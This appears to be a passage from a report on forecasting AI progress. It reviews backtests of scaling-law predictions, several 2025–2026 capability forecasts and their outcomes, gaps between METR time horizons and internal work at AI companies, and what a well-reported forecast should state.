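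More recent tests are reported in more detail but predict smaller runs. In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025) fitted a loss formula with four constants to five models and used it to predict runs that needed about 300 times as much compute as the five together. That ratio excludes the compute for a search over 435 small models, used to choose the designs. When they included models that required more compute in the fit, they also predicted the average error of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 17 benchmarks to within one percentage point. Individual benchmarks were harder to predict, as one would expect, because averaging removes much of the noise.

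*Predict before you train* (2026) reports a test on models of particle-physics data. The researchers trained five larger models after fitting the curve, so the results could not influence the fit. The biggest of them used 113 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. The forecasts missed by 0.26 per cent on average and 0.66 per cent at most. This supports extrapolating over two orders of magnitude in compute when the training recipe is well controlled. It is weaker evidence about language models, and all five results come from one model family.

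*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicted benchmark accuracy with average errors below 3 percentage points, but its target runs used at most 6.7 times the compute of the runs in the fit. It also varied the cut-off between fitted and held-out runs, as a good backtest should. The fit excluded models scoring within 5 percentage points of random guessing, where results were noisier.

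Small tests can also lead a developer to choose the wrong design. Barseghyan, Vanyan and colleagues (2026), in *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation*, trained image models on all of the ImageNet collection or on a random half of it. Training on the half gave accuracy 0.9 points higher with a budget of 20 million image presentations, but 4.7 points lower with 100 million. A developer who uses forecasts to choose between designs should use backtests to check whether the forecasts identify the better design, as well as how large their errors are.

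### Capability forecasts and their outcomes

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened and found that most had predicted slower progress than occurred (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). He counts three of his own formal forecasts as inside their intervals and two as misses.

| Todd's forecast | Central estimate | Result by October 2026 | His verdict |
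|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% in September 2026 | Miss, too slow |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, end of 2026 | 23% | 53% at the end of 2025 | Miss, too slow |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 6 hours | Passed 3 hours in April 2026 | On track for his range of 5–9 hours |
| Share of work tasks assisted by AI | 12% by 2027 | 5.7% at the end of 2025 | Inside the interval |
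| Yearly revenue rate of frontier AI companies, end of 2026 | $225 billion | OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion in July 2026 | Possibly too high, but inside the interval |

The two benchmark results show that those intervals were too narrow, but not that Todd's intervals are too narrow in general. If all five were 80 per cent intervals, a well-calibrated forecaster would still miss two or more 26 per cent of the time, or 8 per cent of the time if they were 90 per cent intervals. The two misses also share a cause, and the forecasts for the end of 2026 are not yet settled.

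Todd traces the misses to two mistakes. He placed many forecasts halfway between the older trend and the faster one that began in 2024, and progress stayed on the faster one. He also underestimated how quickly low benchmark scores can rise. On the logit scale, going from 2 to 4 per cent is a step of 0.71, close to the 0.81 for going from 10 to 20 per cent, while going from 10 to 12 per cent is a step of only 0.20. A forecaster who expects equal steps in raw accuracy will therefore predict too slow a rise until the score nears the middle of the range. Correcting for noise would not remove this error, because it comes from the choice of axis.

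Other forecasts cannot be sorted this way because they have no published interval. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed that level at least five months earlier. In a survey from December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. He had given this a 7 per cent chance by December 2027. If the solution holds up, his forecast will look poor, but events with that probability should happen about one time in fourteen, so a single case cannot prove it miscalibrated.

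The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has also risen faster than its earlier trend. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November it reported a score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous record. At the earlier rate, a five-point gain would have taken about four months. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra then roughly tied the record, which makes it less likely that Fable's score was a lucky measurement. To judge whether the trend has changed, a forecaster would still need a prediction interval for new record scores that accounts for the error in those scores.

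### Time horizons and work inside AI companies

A forecast can be right about a benchmark and wrong about the work the benchmark is supposed to represent. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that this has happened with time horizons. He used models' scores on the Epoch index to estimate their METR horizons and compared these with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At 80 per cent success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. For the best model on 1 September 2026, he estimates 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's implied figure of about 12 minutes.

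OpenAI's own account sounds more favourable. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It cautioned that overall research progress would probably be slower than its measures of coding and experiments suggest. A second report in November, also titled *Research acceleration*, examined where agents' performance remains uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs models.

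These figures can all be true, because an agent may finish some tasks that take days and still fail one short task in five. If the 46 per cent and the 12 minutes describe similar work, METR's formula gives a 50 per cent horizon of about two hours and a steepness β of about 0.6, close to the value for Claude Opus 4.6 in METR's tests. Success would then fall with task length at about the same rate inside OpenAI as on the benchmark, but from a much lower level.

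Part of the gap at 80 per cent may come from tasks that nobody could complete as written, an objection that Naam discusses. If 15 per cent of internal tasks are impossible, an agent needs to succeed at 94 per cent of the others to reach 80 per cent overall. With β at 0.6, this makes the 80 per cent horizon ten times shorter but reduces the 50 per cent horizon by less than half, so the 50 per cent horizon is the fairer comparison. The gap is still large at 50 per cent, where the horizon is about two hours at OpenAI and roughly one week of work for recent models in METR's latest tests.

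For a forecaster, a constant gap would matter less than a growing one. If real tasks were always 30 times harder in this sense, the trend in the log horizon would have the same slope and every milestone would come later. Naam argues that the gap is growing, citing OpenAI's internal horizon, which rose much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trend implies. Four months is a short period, and OpenAI says that its researchers now give agents more complex tasks. Harder tasks of the same length would hold the measured horizon down. Testing Naam's claim properly would require running each new model on the same sample of internal tasks.

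The two critics' scores for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, vary greatly with the outcome chosen. Todd reports that events have moved at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace and that revenue is ahead of the scenario. Naam finds its time horizons more than 100 times too long when compared with work inside OpenAI and Google.

### What a forecast should report

- The quantity, the date or compute level, and the test that will settle the forecast, including its version.
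- The runs or models in the fit, their range and the distance to the target.
- The formula and axis, with the forecast from at least one plausible alternative.
- The noise in the data, how the forecaster measured it and what they assume about it at the target.
- The level of the interval, and whether it is for an average or a single new result.
- Errors from backtests at a similar distance, with their signs.
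- The conditions, such as the quality of tuning or the computation allowed per task.

In January 2026, Cotra made a forecast that does well on several of these points. She stated the quantity, starting point and formula clearly, and considered an alternative trend. She forecast the longest 50 per cent time horizon on METR's software tasks at the end of 2026, with a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. She started from Claude Opus 4.5, which had a time horizon of about five hours. Extending the 2019 to 2025 trend gave a little under 20 hours, and she raised this because progress might have sped up.

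The measurement was the weak point. METR warned that its task suite gave unreliable results above 16 hours, and almost all of Cotra's range lay above that. The forecast's percentiles also do not separate uncertainty about the trend from error in the final measurement. That error was large. Even after METR added more long tasks, the upper limit for Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the estimate (METR, 2026).

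A backtest would have suggested a higher and wider range. In February 2025 the record was about one hour, set by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With the 210-day doubling time METR reported then, the forecast for Opus 4.5 nine months later would have been 2.5 hours, half the measured value. If that error kept growing at the same rate, the older trend would be too low by a factor of about 2.7 at the end of 2026. Correcting for this would raise its forecast from just under 20 hours to about 50, above Cotra's 80th percentile.

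In March 2026, after Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, Cotra judged the forecast much too low and guessed over 100 hours instead. The result depends on the measurement, and METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, uses a new set of tasks. A week of work is about 40 hours, which is her 80th percentile. Results should exceed a well-calibrated forecaster's 80th percentile one time in five, so a final figure slightly above 40 hours would be an ordinary miss. But at the update's doubling time of 3.6 months, 12 hours in February would grow to about 95 hours by the end of December. A lognormal distribution fitted to her median and 80th percentile gives only about a 1 per cent chance of a result that high, so such a result would mean that her range was too narrow.
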